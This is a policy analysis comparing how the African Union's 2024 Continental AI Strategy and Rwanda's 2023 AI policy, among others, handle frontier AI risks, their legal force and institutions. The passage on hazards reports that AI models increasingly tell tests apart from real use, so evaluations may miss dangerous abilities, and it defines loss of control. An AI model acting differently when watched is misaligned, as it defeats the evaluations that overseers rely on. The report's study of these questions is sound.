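# Safety and risk in the AI strategies of Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa, compared with the African Union's

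## The five documents and the questions asked of each

A national artificial intelligence (AI) strategy sets out how a government plans to develop, use and govern AI over some years. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) counts sixty-seven countries that wrote one between 2017 and 2023. The African Union (AU), the organisation of Africa's 55 states, endorsed its strategy in July 2024. Rwanda, South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya each published a similar document between 2023 and 2025. Much of all five documents is about skills, data, investment and economic growth. This report examines how they treat the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

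| Document | Issuing body | Date | Status | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda: National AI Policy | Ministry of ICT and Innovation | Cabinet approval, 20 April 2023 | Approved policy | Costed over five years |
| African Union: Continental AI Strategy | AU Commission; adopted by the Executive Council | 18–19 July 2024 | Endorsed; guides member states without binding them | 2025–2030 |
| South Africa: National AI Policy Framework | Department of Communications and Digital Technologies | August 2024 | Consultation text, never adopted | None in force |
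| Nigeria: National AI Strategy | Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy | Draft August 2024; published 19 September 2025 | Published strategy | 2025–2029 |
| Kenya: AI Strategy 2025–2030 | Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy | Launched 27 March 2025 | Launched strategy | 2025–2030 |

### How firm the dates are

The AU's Executive Council, made up of ministers from the member states, adopted the strategy at its session in Accra on 18–19 July 2024, according to the strategy itself. The exact day for Rwanda's policy comes from *Rwandan government approves National AI Policy*, by the consultancy Access Partnership. The International Science Council (2026) and the Rwandan news outlet KT Press, in *Rwanda's AI ambition takes shape as Cabinet approves new agency* (2026), give the same month. Access Partnership also calls Rwanda the first African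 country to design such a policy, but the AU's annex lists strategies from Mauritius in 2018 and from Algeria and Egypt in 2021.

Kenya launched its AI strategy on 27 March 2025, according to *Poised to be an AI powerhouse*, a page on BMZ Digital.Global from the German development ministry, which supported the drafting. The Kenyan ministry's own announcement, *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025-2030 launched*, is undated.

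Nigeria's strategy has three dates, and writers mix them up. The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy released the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024) in August 2024, with "DRAFT" on its pages. Ozibo (2025), in *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity*, reported a launch in Lagos the following April. The ministry's later text, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), has 19 September 2025 in its file name, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, gives the same date in *Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy released National Artificial Intelligence*. IAPP's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* dates the strategy to 2024, which fits only the draft. Even "published" may overstate how settled the strategy is, because in March 2026 Tech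 Economy's *Nigeria AI strategy* (2026) still described it as ready for rollout, with final approval expected from the National Assembly.

South Africa's document, the *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2024), differs from the other four in status. Its subtitle is "Towards the Development of South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy". McLeod (2024), in *South Africa publishes national AI policy framework*, reported that the department called it a "first step" and wanted feedback from industry. Baker McKenzie's *South Africa Advances in AI Innovation with a draft National Policy Framework* (2024) described it as non-binding and open for comment. No adopted policy followed. The department published a full draft policy on 10 April 2026, but it was withdrawn barely two weeks later, according to DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial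 Intelligence Policy* (2026). The 2024 framework is therefore a proposal, and it would be unfair to read its omissions as the South African government's settled view.

### What a strategy, a policy, a framework and a law can oblige

The documents' titles are a poor guide to their legal force. A strategy sets goals and lists actions for a fixed period. Ministers can instruct their own departments to carry it out, and journalists, legislators and donors can embarrass them if they don't, but a company can ignore it without breaking the law. A policy is a government's decided position on a subject, often approved by Cabinet. It guides ministries and budgets and frequently announces which laws the government intends to propose, but it creates no offences or fines. In South Africa, a policy framework is an outline from which officials later write the policy.

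A law, by contrast, is passed by parliament and enforced by courts, and it can oblige private companies to register, submit to inspection, report accidents or pay penalties. Regulations, which a minister or agency makes under powers granted by a law, can do the same within that law's limits. South African lawyers at Werksmans wrote that the framework was intended to form the basis of a national AI policy, which would in turn form the basis of regulations, and that an AI Act might follow. South Africa is still at the framework stage. The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, the same month the South African framework appeared.

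Nigeria shows why the distinction between a strategy and a law matters for safety. Its strategy proposes an AI governance regulatory body and a risk management framework. According to IAPP, legislators have separately introduced several AI bills, which parliament consolidated in December 2024. The strategy's proposal can persuade legislators, but a regulator needs a statute to order a developer to withdraw a dangerous system, either one of those bills or an existing act that is broad enough. Some binding rules already exist alongside the strategies, mostly on personal data. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that keeps a database of AI initiatives, lists the Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023 among the foundations of Nigeria's strategy (*National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)*, 2026) and Kenya's Data Protection Act among those of Kenya's (*Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy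 2025–2030*, 2026).

The softer documents still have some value, because a government can build on them. Rwanda's Cabinet approved the national AI policy in 2023 and a National Artificial Intelligence Agency in June 2026.

The continental strategy is one step further from enforcement than the national ones, because the AU gives its member states "the ultimate and critical responsibility" for "domesticating" it, which means writing and carrying out national strategies. Rwanda finished its policy fifteen months before the AU strategy, so any similarities between the two cannot come from Rwanda following the AU.

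### Which dangers count

An advanced-AI hazard is a danger from very capable general-purpose AI, chiefly large-scale misuse and loss of control. The best available survey of these hazards is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues. It is the second edition of a scientific assessment that governments started at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and over 100 experts contributed to it. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda are among the countries that nominated members of its advisory panel, but South Africa is not on the panel's list. The panel gave only technical feedback, and neither the panel nor the report endorses any policy.

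Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers AI-generated content and criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover loss of control and ordinary unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code. The systemic risks, which arise from wide deployment across society, are disruption of the labour market and damage to people's ability to make their own decisions.

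Large-scale misuse, the deliberate use of AI to do mass harm, corresponds to the severe end of the malicious-use group. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they report that criminals and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. They also note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. They also found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so evaluations could miss a dangerous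 ability.

The definition excludes four more familiar problems that African strategies discuss a good deal. The first is bias, as when a lender's model, trained mostly on men's repayment records, turns down women who would have repaid. The second is a breach of privacy, as when a clinic's chatbot shows one patient's test results to another. The third is job loss, as when a transcription firm dismisses its typists after buying speech-recognition software. The fourth is ordinary cybercrime, as when a fraudster clones a relative's voice and asks for a mobile-money transfer. By contrast, a group that uses AI agents to find flaws in the software of a national power grid, and then shuts the grid down, has committed large-scale misuse. The tools in these last two cases may overlap heavily, but the cases differ in how many people one attack can hurt.

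This scope is narrower than that of Bengio and colleagues, who count job loss as a systemic risk and scams as malicious use. This report leaves both aside because preparing for them does not prepare a state for an engineered pathogen or for an AI system that its operators cannot stop. Job loss happens when systems do what their owners want, and the remedies are retraining and labour policy. Scams hurt victims one at a time, and police forces already have some means of dealing with them. A strategy could score highly on "AI risk" in the broad sense and contain nothing on engineered pathogens or AI systems that cannot be stopped.

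Bengio and colleagues covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects in the 2025 edition, but dropped them in 2026 to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They present this as a division of labour with other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel. The change does not imply that bias matters less, and bias may well matter more at present in a country where few people use AI and most systems come from abroad. Bengio and colleagues put adoption across much of Africa at probably below 10%, and they warn that risks may show up differently from one country to another.

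Cyberattacks are the hardest to classify. The AU's strategy lists "cyber-attacks, fraud, scams, impersonation" as a single item, without indicating whether this means crimes like phone theft or attacks on targets like a central bank. A fair rule is to count such a phrase as ordinary cybercrime unless the surrounding text ties it to critical infrastructure, national security or harm to large numbers of people.

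The 2026 categories also came after all five documents, so judging the documents by them risks hindsight. Rwanda's Cabinet approved its policy in April 2023, some months before the Bletchley summit, where governments jointly recognised frontier risks from misuse and failures of control, so we can infer rather little from the policy's silence on those risks. Kenya launched its strategy in March 2025, two months after the first *International AI Safety Report* came out, and Nigeria published its final text later still, so both countries had far more to draw on.

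### Mention, commitment and assignment

A strategy can "address" a hazard at three levels. A mention names the hazard, a commitment promises some action on it, and an assignment gives a named body the duty to act. Assignments account for most of the difference between a serious plan and a decorative one, but each also needs to be checked for powers, a deadline and money.

Any of the three can be missing on its own. An office that can only convene meetings cannot make a company hand over test results. A duty with no deadline tends to be left to the next minister. Rwanda's policy lacked most of its funding when it was approved. The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, reported that the policy would need $76.5 million over five years, of which at least $1.2 million, under 2%, was already funded or budgeted. A later budget may have closed some of the gap.

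One line of the continental strategy shows how the levels work. In a section on global AI governance, the AU recommends that its Commission, the organisation's secretariat, coordinate and lead Africa's participation in global debates on AI governance and "future planetary and existential risks of AI". The line clearly mentions catastrophic danger, since an existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. It also contains a modest commitment to take part in debates, which involves no testing of AI systems or emergency planning. The AU placed it under "High-Level Recommendations", which is softer than a pledge. The line clearly assigns the task to the Commission.

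The line is less specific about powers, deadline and budget. The associated actions include a coordination mechanism that gives the Commission an oversight role alongside member states, regional economic communities and AU organs. The Commission can convene them and seek common positions, but it cannot compel anybody. The line has no deadline beyond the strategy's general window of 2025 to 2030, with a review in 2027. It also has no budget. The AU undertakes to invest and to "mobilise financing" with partners, but names no sum. All three levels are present on paper, but I would still call the result weak, because everything depends on what the Commission's staff can spare, which a keyword count would not show.

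### When a hazard is absent

A claim that a document contains nothing on a hazard holds only for the version searched. The AU circulated a validation text, the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), in May 2024, two months before the Executive Council adopted the final one. Nigeria's public engagement on its strategy continued until January 2025, months after the August 2024 draft, and the ministry released the result as a "living document". Finding no mention of biological weapons in the August 2024 draft therefore doesn't show that the September 2025 text omits them.

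Searching for exact phrases can also miss relevant passages. A search of the continental strategy for "loss of control" would miss its account of a 2021 resolution of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which calls on states to maintain human control over AI. That is close to the same worry in the language of human rights law, and judging whether it counts as a mention of the hazard requires reading the passage.

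## African Union: the Continental AI Strategy of 2024

### From a working group to the Executive Council

The AU began work on a common approach to AI in 2019, when its ministers for communication and digital technology met in Sharm El Sheikh and asked member states to form a working group. The group would study a common African position on AI, a training framework and a think tank. The same committee of ministers approved a conceptual framework in Addis Ababa in November 2023. According to the AU, the Executive Council then endorsed the framework and told the Commission to speed up work on a full strategy.

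The Commission held online consultations in April 2024 on four topics, including risk and ethical governance, and had a draft ready for validation in May. African ministers endorsed the strategy unanimously in June, according to the African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024), and the Executive Council adopted it five weeks later. The executive summary has five focus areas, but the main text has six because it treats governance as a separate area.

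The Commission's Department of Infrastructure and Energy led the drafting. Contributors came from the AU's political affairs, human rights and police bodies, from United Nations agencies, and from five regional economic communities, which are blocs of neighbouring states such as ECOWAS in West Africa. The African Union acknowledged in the May draft that UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, gave technical and financial support. The drafters relied on UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and on its Ethical Impact Assessment, which helps project teams judge the ethical effects of a system they are building. UNESCO's approach is mostly about rights, fairness and accountability, so a strategy based on it would probably put bias and privacy first, whatever the drafters thought about more extreme dangers.

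### Where risk stands in the structure

The strategy has three chapters, covering the context, the strategy itself and implementation. Its mission statement gives equal weight to using AI for development, minimising its risks and building African capabilities. However, only five of the fifteen action areas deal mainly with risks or their control: governance and regulation (the first), information integrity (the seventh), ethical principles (the tenth), technical standards for safety and security (the eleventh) and African participation in global AI governance (the fourteenth). The others cover adoption, data, skills, start-ups, research, investment and partnerships.

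The subsection "Addressing AI Safety and Security" takes up about two of the main text's roughly sixty pages, after long passages on farming, health, schools and start-ups. The AU estimates that generative AI could add $110 billion to $220 billion a year to African output if the continent captured 5% of the global benefit. It gives no comparable estimate of any harm, and it concedes that evidence on AI's social and economic impact in Africa is lacking.

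### The harms the AU names

The main list of risks has ten entries in four groups.

- **Environmental risks:** emissions from energy use, the fresh water that data centres consume for cooling, and electronic waste, all in a single entry.
- **System-level risks:** bias and discrimination, and breaches of privacy.
- **Structural risks:** wider gender gaps, job displacement, the AI divide between those with and without access, and infringement of intellectual property.
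- **Risks to African values:** damage to social cohesion from disinformation and hate speech, threats to democracy and human rights, and the misuse of indigenous knowledge.

None of the ten is an advanced-AI hazard. The entry on democracy comes closest, since it includes election manipulation and unlawful surveillance. It also includes the worry that AI built outside Africa may undermine national sovereignty, which the International AI Safety Report's categories don't capture well. This is a reasonable fear for a continent that imports most of its AI, and it explains why the AU returns so often to local data, languages and computing power.

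Throughout the strategy, the AU presents generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, as worsening existing harms, and connects it with disinformation, deepfakes, copyright violations and loss of privacy. It also objects to models that work mainly in English, because they may spread the worldview of richer countries and crowd out African languages. On education, it cites UNESCO guidance that would set a minimum age for unsupervised conversations with such tools.

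The subsection on safety and security begins by defining AI systems as safe and secure when unauthorised and malicious actors cannot get into them, when no data breaches occur, and when operators quickly find and contain any breach that does happen. This is a definition of information security. A chatbot that gave a paying customer accurate instructions for making a nerve agent would meet it, because nobody had broken in and no data had leaked. An AI agent that pursued a goal its operator never intended would also meet it, as long as nobody had hacked the agent.

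Beyond its definition, the AU notes that generative AI and large language models are advancing quickly and creating new safety problems, and it sorts the threats into three kinds. Digital threats include cyberattacks, fraud, impersonation, child sexual abuse images and illegal surveillance. Political threats come from synthetic media that erode trust in government. Physical threats arise as generative AI becomes part of critical infrastructure and military systems, though the AU does not say whether it means attacks on those systems or malfunctions.

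The AU's discussion of cyberattacks amounts to a mention of large-scale misuse, because it describes them as a growing threat to peace and security and wants states to be able to detect, withstand and recover from threats to critical infrastructure. The AU does not mention biological misuse, and it discusses pandemics only as problems that AI can help address.

Its treatment of military AI is short but more concrete. Besides autonomous weapon systems and the general weaponisation of AI, the AU describes how AI could start or widen a war. A system wrongly predicts an attack, and the government relying on it raises its military readiness. Neighbouring countries respond by raising theirs, which the system may then treat as confirmation of its prediction. The AU calls this a feedback loop. This is the only passage in the strategy that explains step by step how an AI error could lead to deaths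 on a large scale. The scenario involves neither misuse nor loss of control, because the commanders could switch the system off at any point.

The strategy mentions human control in its account of the African Commission's 2021 resolution, which would require human control and make that requirement a human rights principle. This mention is weak because the resolution appears in a list of earlier African initiatives and none of the fifteen action areas addresses it. None of the strategy's eight guiding principles covers human control.

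A word search of the July 2024 text gives these results.

| Term | What the strategy contains |
|---|---|
| Existential | One use, in the line on the Commission's part in global debates |
| Catastrophic | Nothing |
| Frontier | Only in two footnotes: the title and web address of a McKinsey report on generative AI and productivity, and the web address of a British government paper |
| General-purpose | Only "General Purpose Technology", in the list of abbreviations |
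| Loss of control | Nothing; the passage on the 2021 resolution is the nearest |
| Biological | Nothing |
| Autonomous weapons | One use, in the safety subsection |

The British paper, an annex to a discussion paper on frontier AI, covers the safety and security risks of generative AI. The AU cites it as the source for its three kinds of threat. So at least some of the drafters knew the frontier-risk literature, and they seem more likely to have left out loss of control because of other priorities or a tight schedule than because they were unaware of it.

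The AU also addresses very capable systems, in its own terms. In the "Call for Action" near the front of the strategy, it asks member states, which can pass laws, to develop regulatory instruments for the "safety and security challenges of advanced and complex AI Systems". Read generously, this is a commitment on frontier AI. But the main chapters don't return to it. They don't define an advanced system or set a threshold of computing power or capability at which stricter rules would begin, so a government that wanted to comply would have to decide for itself which systems to regulate.

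### What the AU asks for on safety

Most of the safety duties fall on the Commission or member states. The main ones are below, with the dates the AU set for them.

| Measure | Who acts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year implementation plan | AU Commission | None |
| Research on short-, medium- and long-term risks | AU Commission, with African researchers | None |
| Annual Conference on AI Safety and Security in Africa | AU Commission | None for the first meeting |
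| Expert group on AI, peace and security | AU Commission | None |
| Advisory Board on AI | AU | 2025–2026 |
| Centre of excellence on AI safety and security | AU | 2025–2026 |
| Regional AI Ethics Board | AU or regional level | None |
| Independent national bodies to oversee AI use | Member states, with AU support | None |
| Public registers of AI systems and incidents | Nobody named | None |
| Stronger national cybersecurity | Member states | None |

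The AI Ethics Board comes closest to a check on frontier developers. It would review applications from research groups that want to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" with a potentially significant effect on African societies. However, the strategy does not require groups to apply or give the board power to refuse them. The AU also observes that the United States, China, the European Union, Britain and India dominate AI development. A laboratory in California has little reason to send its plans to an African board unless it needs something in return, such as access to a market.

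The centre of excellence would study risks to the digital space, political systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure. Its remit resembles an AI safety institute's but includes only analysis, not model testing. The centre could tell a government that its power grid is exposed to AI-assisted attacks, but it would need measurements from someone with access to a particular new model to say how good that model is at carrying them out.

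The AU's provisions on **testing** are scattered. It calls for impact assessments before and after a system's release to find harm to women and to Africa's diverse communities. It also wants incentives for citizens to look for bias and "high-risk issues" through bounty contests, which pay people for finding flaws, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Its clearest demand for approval before use is for "pre-emptive validation" of AI tools in schools, which would cover a maths tutoring app but not the general-purpose model it runs on.

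The strategy's provisions on **standards** are thinner than its summary of action areas suggests. The eleventh area promises technical standards to make AI systems safe and secure across the continent. The safety subsection then recommends "the highest standard of AI safety and security", but its list of actions doesn't include writing a standard or name a body to write one. Elsewhere the AU calls for standards for government purchasing of AI, which could matter a good deal because ministries are large customers and can refuse to buy.

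**Incident reporting** depends on the transparency registers. Each would list the AI systems in use in member states, the people they may affect, any incidents and how to complain. This is a sensible way to record failures such as a welfare system wrongly cutting off payments. The registers would miss a dangerous near-accident in a developer's own laboratory, because no company has a duty to report one. The AU also doesn't say who would keep the registers.

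The AU gives regional economic communities a supporting role, in which they help governments find gaps in their laws, take part in regional councils on AI governance, and host forums where states compare experience. It gives them no safety task of their own. This seems a missed opportunity, because a bloc could probably afford a technical team that few of its members could fund alone.

The AU is more ambitious on research. It calls for African-led work on the short-, medium- and long-term risks of AI, and proposes to support it with research funding, fellowships and university chairs. It also mentions an African AI risk profile. The long-term work could cover loss of control and mass-casualty misuse if a future research programme includes them.

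### Deadlines and money

In 2025 and 2026, the AU planned to start work on governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising, training, the Advisory Board and the centres of excellence. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects begin only in 2028. A government that waits for the AU to finish its safety institutions before writing its own rules might therefore wait most of the decade.

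The strategy has no budget and does not give the cost of any safety measure. The AU instead plans a regional fund for responsible AI, a financing strategy and two forums on "Financing Responsible AI for Africa" between 2025 and 2030. It says that African governments and companies should be the main investors, but calls the African private sector's current contribution insignificant.

Monitoring has a similar weakness. An African AI readiness index would track each state's progress in the priority areas of its own national strategy, so a state that left advanced-AI hazards out of its strategy would not score lower for ignoring them.

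### The other "continental strategy": AUDA-NEPAD's white paper and roadmap

The African Union Development Agency (AUDA-NEPAD) produced its own AI documents at almost the same time, and people regularly mistake them for the strategy. The agency works through the African Union High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies, an expert group that had published a report on AI for African development in 2021. Afadhali (2024) reported in March 2024 that the agency was collecting comments on a draft strategy and roadmap for 2024–2033, and described the panel's draft as the continent's AI strategy. The Executive Council adopted the Commission's separate text four months later.

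The agency's white paper is *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI for Africa Towards Achievement of AU Agenda 2063*, and the cited copy (AUDA-NEPAD, 2024) is dated April 2024. CIPESA (2024), an African centre for research on digital policy, expected it to make scattered national efforts more coherent. The later version of the accompanying roadmap, AUDA-NEPAD's *Roadmap* for 2025–2030, is easy to confuse with the Commission's strategy because it covers the same years and its text refers to it as "This Continental Strategy".

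The two sets of documents have different authority. The Executive Council tasked the Commission with writing a strategy and adopted the result. An expert panel wrote the white paper and roadmap with support from IDRC, a Canadian development funder. IDRC's *Towards an Africa-wide strategy for artificial intelligence* describes them as calling for a continent-wide strategy. The agency's staff did contribute to the Commission's text, which cites the panel's 2021 report but not the 2024 white paper.

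The agency seems to have been more specific about regulation. According to press coverage, its early 2024 draft proposed certification bodies to assess and benchmark AI systems, regulatory sandboxes for testing them safely, and national AI councils to monitor their use.

- **Certification.** The Commission's strategy has no certification scheme. Its nearest equivalents are the validation of educational tools and a remark that states may lack rules for approving AI as a medical device.
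- **Testing.** Both sets of documents favour sandboxes, in which a regulator relaxes the rules for a limited trial and watches it closely. The Commission presents them mainly as a way to help innovators and open up data, so they would not necessarily tell anyone whether a system was dangerous.
- **National councils.** The Commission asks for bodies or councils of all interested parties to prepare strategies and oversee governance frameworks, and separately for independent institutions to enforce standards and provide redress. This separation is an improvement on a single council, since a body on which AI companies sit should not be the one that punishes them.

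Anyone who credits "the AU strategy" with certification bodies has most likely been reading about the agency's draft.

### What the Union has done since

The African Union's Peace and Security Council, its standing body for preventing and managing conflict, held its first session on AI on 13 June 2024, the date of the press release on the ministers' endorsement. It has since become the most active part of the Union on AI risk. In its *Communiqué* (2024), the Council asked the Commission for a study of AI's effects on peace, security and democracy, frameworks to govern AI in military operations, and an advisory group that would propose options for continental governance and report every six months. It also called for a Common African Position, the AU's term for an agreed negotiating line, and asked a legal expert to prepare another on the laws of war. The Council was enthusiastic about AI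 too, and asked for it to be used in all peace processes and in early warning of conflicts.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the Addis Ababa research organisation Amani Africa, reports that at its second session, in March 2025, the Council called for an African charter on AI and stressed the value of an "AU Watch Center" to follow AI developments worldwide and keep member states informed. Both ideas would have gone beyond the strategy. The Commission set up the Advisory Group on Governance, Peace and Security that month. According to ENA's *AU Highlights AI’s Transformative Potential for Peace, Security and Governance*, the Commission's chairperson, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, commended the Council for the group, but much of his address concerned AI's benefits, such as tracing terrorist money, exposing corruption and detecting election fraud.

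The Commission had its five-year implementation plan by April 2025. Future Media News (2025) listed seven aims for the AU's support to member states under the plan. One addresses risk through legal frameworks against AI bias and misuse, and the others cover talent, investment, adoption, research, cooperation and national planning. African governments also signed an Africa Declaration on AI that year, outside the strategy. In May the Commission and Ethiopia held a policy dialogue on AI regulation with delegates from over 40 countries, according to iAfrica.

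In February 2026, heads of state at the AU Assembly named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as the Assembly's champion for AI and digital health. They also decided to hold an AI for Africa Conference every year, after a first one in Cape Town in September 2025. It is unclear whether this will also serve as the annual conference on safety and security that the strategy promised. The AI conference's name and its origin in South Africa's G20 presidency suggest a broader event.

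The African Union Peace and Security Council met on AI again at ministerial level on 16 April 2026, and its *Communiqué* (2026) is a good measure of progress. The Council asked the Commission to speed up the study and the Common African Position, twenty-two months after first requesting them. It told the Commission to "explore the establishment" of an African Centre of Excellence on AI, which implies that no such centre existed, although the strategy had scheduled its centres for 2025–2026. The African Fund for AI that it pressed for would pay for infrastructure and start-ups. The Council did not mention the Watch Center, and instead asked the Commission and the Advisory Group to keep monitoring AI and to send periodic reports that cover emerging risks.

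The Council backed rules that follow the principle of "meaningful human control", which in the debate on autonomous weapons means that a person, not a machine, must decide to use force. The Council tied the principle to international humanitarian law, so it applies most naturally to armed conflict. Even so, a political organ of the Union has now recommended human control, which the 2024 strategy covered in its background chapter. The Council also voiced concern about cybercrime, disinformation and the possible weaponisation of AI, but did not mention biological misuse or AI systems that escape their operators.

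Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, see the April session as a shift from enthusiasm to realism. That is a fair description of its tone, but the omissions they list show that the shift is far from complete. They want the Council to look harder at lethal autonomous weapons, AI-guided drones and algorithmic targeting, which are already pressing concerns because drones have become a favoured weapon in several African conflicts. They also ask for more attention to the environment, jobs and surveillance, and warn that different parts of the AU are making AI policy without enough coordination, a warning that the duplicate continental strategies support.

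By October 2026 the Advisory Group was the only continental body working on AI risk with a clear mandate. It roughly matches the expert group on peace and security described in the strategy. It advises but has no laboratory and no authority over developers, so it is not an AI safety institute. African governments more broadly were writing strategies faster than they were building the institutions to carry them out, according to a study by the Lawyers Hub, a Nairobi policy organisation, and France's development agency, reported in iAfrica's *Lawyers Hub and AFD Report Urges Africa-Europe Reset on AI Governance* (2026). Regional blocs have started to act, and the same article describes an AI fund and coordination framework that the East African Community has adopted.

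The strategy may matter more in diplomacy than in enforcement. *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (Spiniello, 2026) treats it as an example of how African states can agree on their priorities before international negotiations are nearly over, at a time when a few powers control the infrastructure and set the agenda. The AU gave its Commission the task of speaking on existential risk at forums like the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. A Common African Position would have been useful there, but in April the Council was still waiting for one.

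### The AU's line on safety

The AU treats AI safety mainly as protection against cyber intrusion, disinformation, discrimination and abuse of rights, with military AI as a separate concern that needs more study. Its strategy mentions existential risk once, as a subject for global debate, and does not address biological misuse or AI systems that escape human control. The AU asks each member state for risk-based regulation, an independent oversight body and rules for "advanced and complex" AI, a term it does not define. It also calls for public registers of AI systems and incidents but does not say who should keep them. It does not require powerful models to pass a test before release, and it sets no penalty for states that do not follow its recommendations.

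## Rwanda: the National AI Policy of 2023

### The authors and the drafting dates

Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation developed the National AI Policy with the Rwanda Utilities Regulatory Authority (RURA), which regulates services such as telecommunications, energy and water. According to the ministry's *The National AI Policy*, three organisations supported them: FAIR Forward, an AI programme run by GIZ, the German government's development agency; the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR) in Kigali, part of a World Economic Forum network that tries out rules for new technologies; and The Future Society, a think tank that works on AI governance. The drafters consulted more than 120 people and also ran surveys and interviews.

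The ministry's published text is a summary that refers readers to a longer document for the full list of activities, indicators and participants. An omission from the summary is weaker evidence than an omission from the AU's complete strategy, because the longer document may cover what the summary omits.

Most of the drafting happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The ministry and RURA engaged The Future Society in 2020–2021, according to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting on internet policy. A framework for measuring Rwanda's readiness for AI, which Digital Policy Alert dates to 3 October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, already used nearly the same headings as the policy. The Digital Watch Observatory, an online library of digital policy, lists *The National AI Policy of Rwanda* under April 2022. This is weaker evidence of early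 drafting, because the date is exactly one year before Cabinet approved the policy and the year may be a mistake.

### Six priority areas

The ministry groups its six priority areas into enablers, accelerators and a single safeguard. For these areas, it makes 14 recommendations and sets out a five-year plan of 75 activities that starts in the 2023/24 financial year.

| Priority area | Group | Recommendations | Activities |
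|---|---|---|---|
| Skills and AI literacy | Enabler | 4 | 21 |
| Infrastructure and computing capacity | Enabler | 2 | 18 |
| Data strategy | Enabler | 1 | 7 |
| AI in the public sector | Accelerator | 3 | 10 |
| AI in the private sector | Accelerator | 2 | 12 |
| Ethical guidelines | Safeguard | 2 | 7 |

Most recommendations aim to build an AI economy. They include fellowships for doctoral students, a teacher corps for AI and data subjects, a co-investment fund for start-ups and a Presidential Council of academic and industry leaders to raise AI's profile. The infrastructure plans are ambitious for a small country and include a blueprint for a data centre large enough to serve the whole continent.

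KT Press reported that Paula Ingabire, the ICT minister, said 70% of the policy is about skills, but skills account for only 21 of the 75 activities (28%) in the published plan. She may have meant the budget or the longer document. Safeguards account for under a tenth of the activities.

### Where risk enters

The ministry opens the policy by calling AI's opportunities "inextricably connected with risks which require ethical principles and precautions". The published text uses the word "risk" about ten times, four of them for financial risk, as with a fund to share the cost of experimental projects in government. The ministry does not name bias, deepfakes or fraud. It comes closest to naming a specific harm when it says AI is reshaping labour markets, which it gives as a reason to train people.

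The policy mentions safety once, in its recommendation on ethical guidelines, where the ministry calls for "ethical and safety precautions" so that AI benefits citizens and does not harm them. Security means secure data sharing and cloud computing. The ministry treats trust mostly as a condition for adoption, because people who distrust AI won't use it. It proposes to build trust by training regulators, and it measures success by the number of civil servants trained, which doesn't show whether they can examine a model afterwards.

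The policy does not mention any of the advanced-AI hazards, so it makes no commitments on them and assigns no one responsibility for them. The words "frontier", "general-purpose", "catastrophic", "existential", "misuse", "weapon" and "biological" do not appear in the published text, and the ministry does not discuss cyberattacks or AI systems that escape their operators' control.

RURA's ethical principles, which accompany the policy, come closest to addressing human control. The five principles are beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no harm), autonomy, justice and explicability (making it possible for people to understand how a system works). In a June 2024 article on allAfrica, Victor Muvunyi, a senior technologist at the ministry, explained autonomy as preserving human control so that AI systems do not overly control or manipulate individuals. That would cover a lending app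 that pressures a borrower into a bad loan, but it doesn't address whether an operator could stop an AI agent that had copied itself to another company's servers. Non-maleficence is broad enough to cover an engineered pathogen, but it doesn't specify what officials should do about one.

The policy does much better at making commitments and assigning responsibility on ordinary ethical risk. The ministry gives nearly every activity a lead body and a place in the five-year calendar, which the AU did for few of its safety measures. RURA is to promote the guidelines, bring together regulators from the sectors where AI matters, run an annual consultation and update the guidelines every three years. It is also to set up regulatory sandboxes, which the AU also favours. The plan counts how many companies and public institutions use the guidelines, but does not track whether anyone was harmed.

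### How far the timing explains the gaps

Timing explains much of what the policy omits about generative AI. The drafters had held their consultations and settled the headings before ChatGPT appeared, and Cabinet approved the policy less than five months afterwards. They could have added a paragraph in that time but probably not redone the work. The Bletchley summit took place after the approval.

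It explains less about the rest. Researchers had been warning about loss of control for years before 2022, and cyberattacks on infrastructure were already an old worry. Conversational AI was not new to the drafters either. The ministry's page *Artificial Intelligence Background*, which describes the AI policy as still being drafted, also lists a C4IR project with the digital health company Babylon to govern chatbots in health care.

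A better explanation is that the drafters left risk to RURA's guidelines and focused the policy on growth. The published text omits even bias, a common topic in AI ethics in 2021, so its omission of pathogens is weak evidence of what the drafters thought about them. RURA could fill the gap by adding a section on misuse or human control to the guidelines, without Cabinet approving a new policy. Under the three-year cycle, the first update would come in about 2026.

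### Who may do what

The policy spreads responsibility across several bodies, and only some of them have powers over companies.

| Body | Task | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Office, in the ministry | Coordinate and monitor the policy, promote responsible AI, speak for Rwanda abroad | None |
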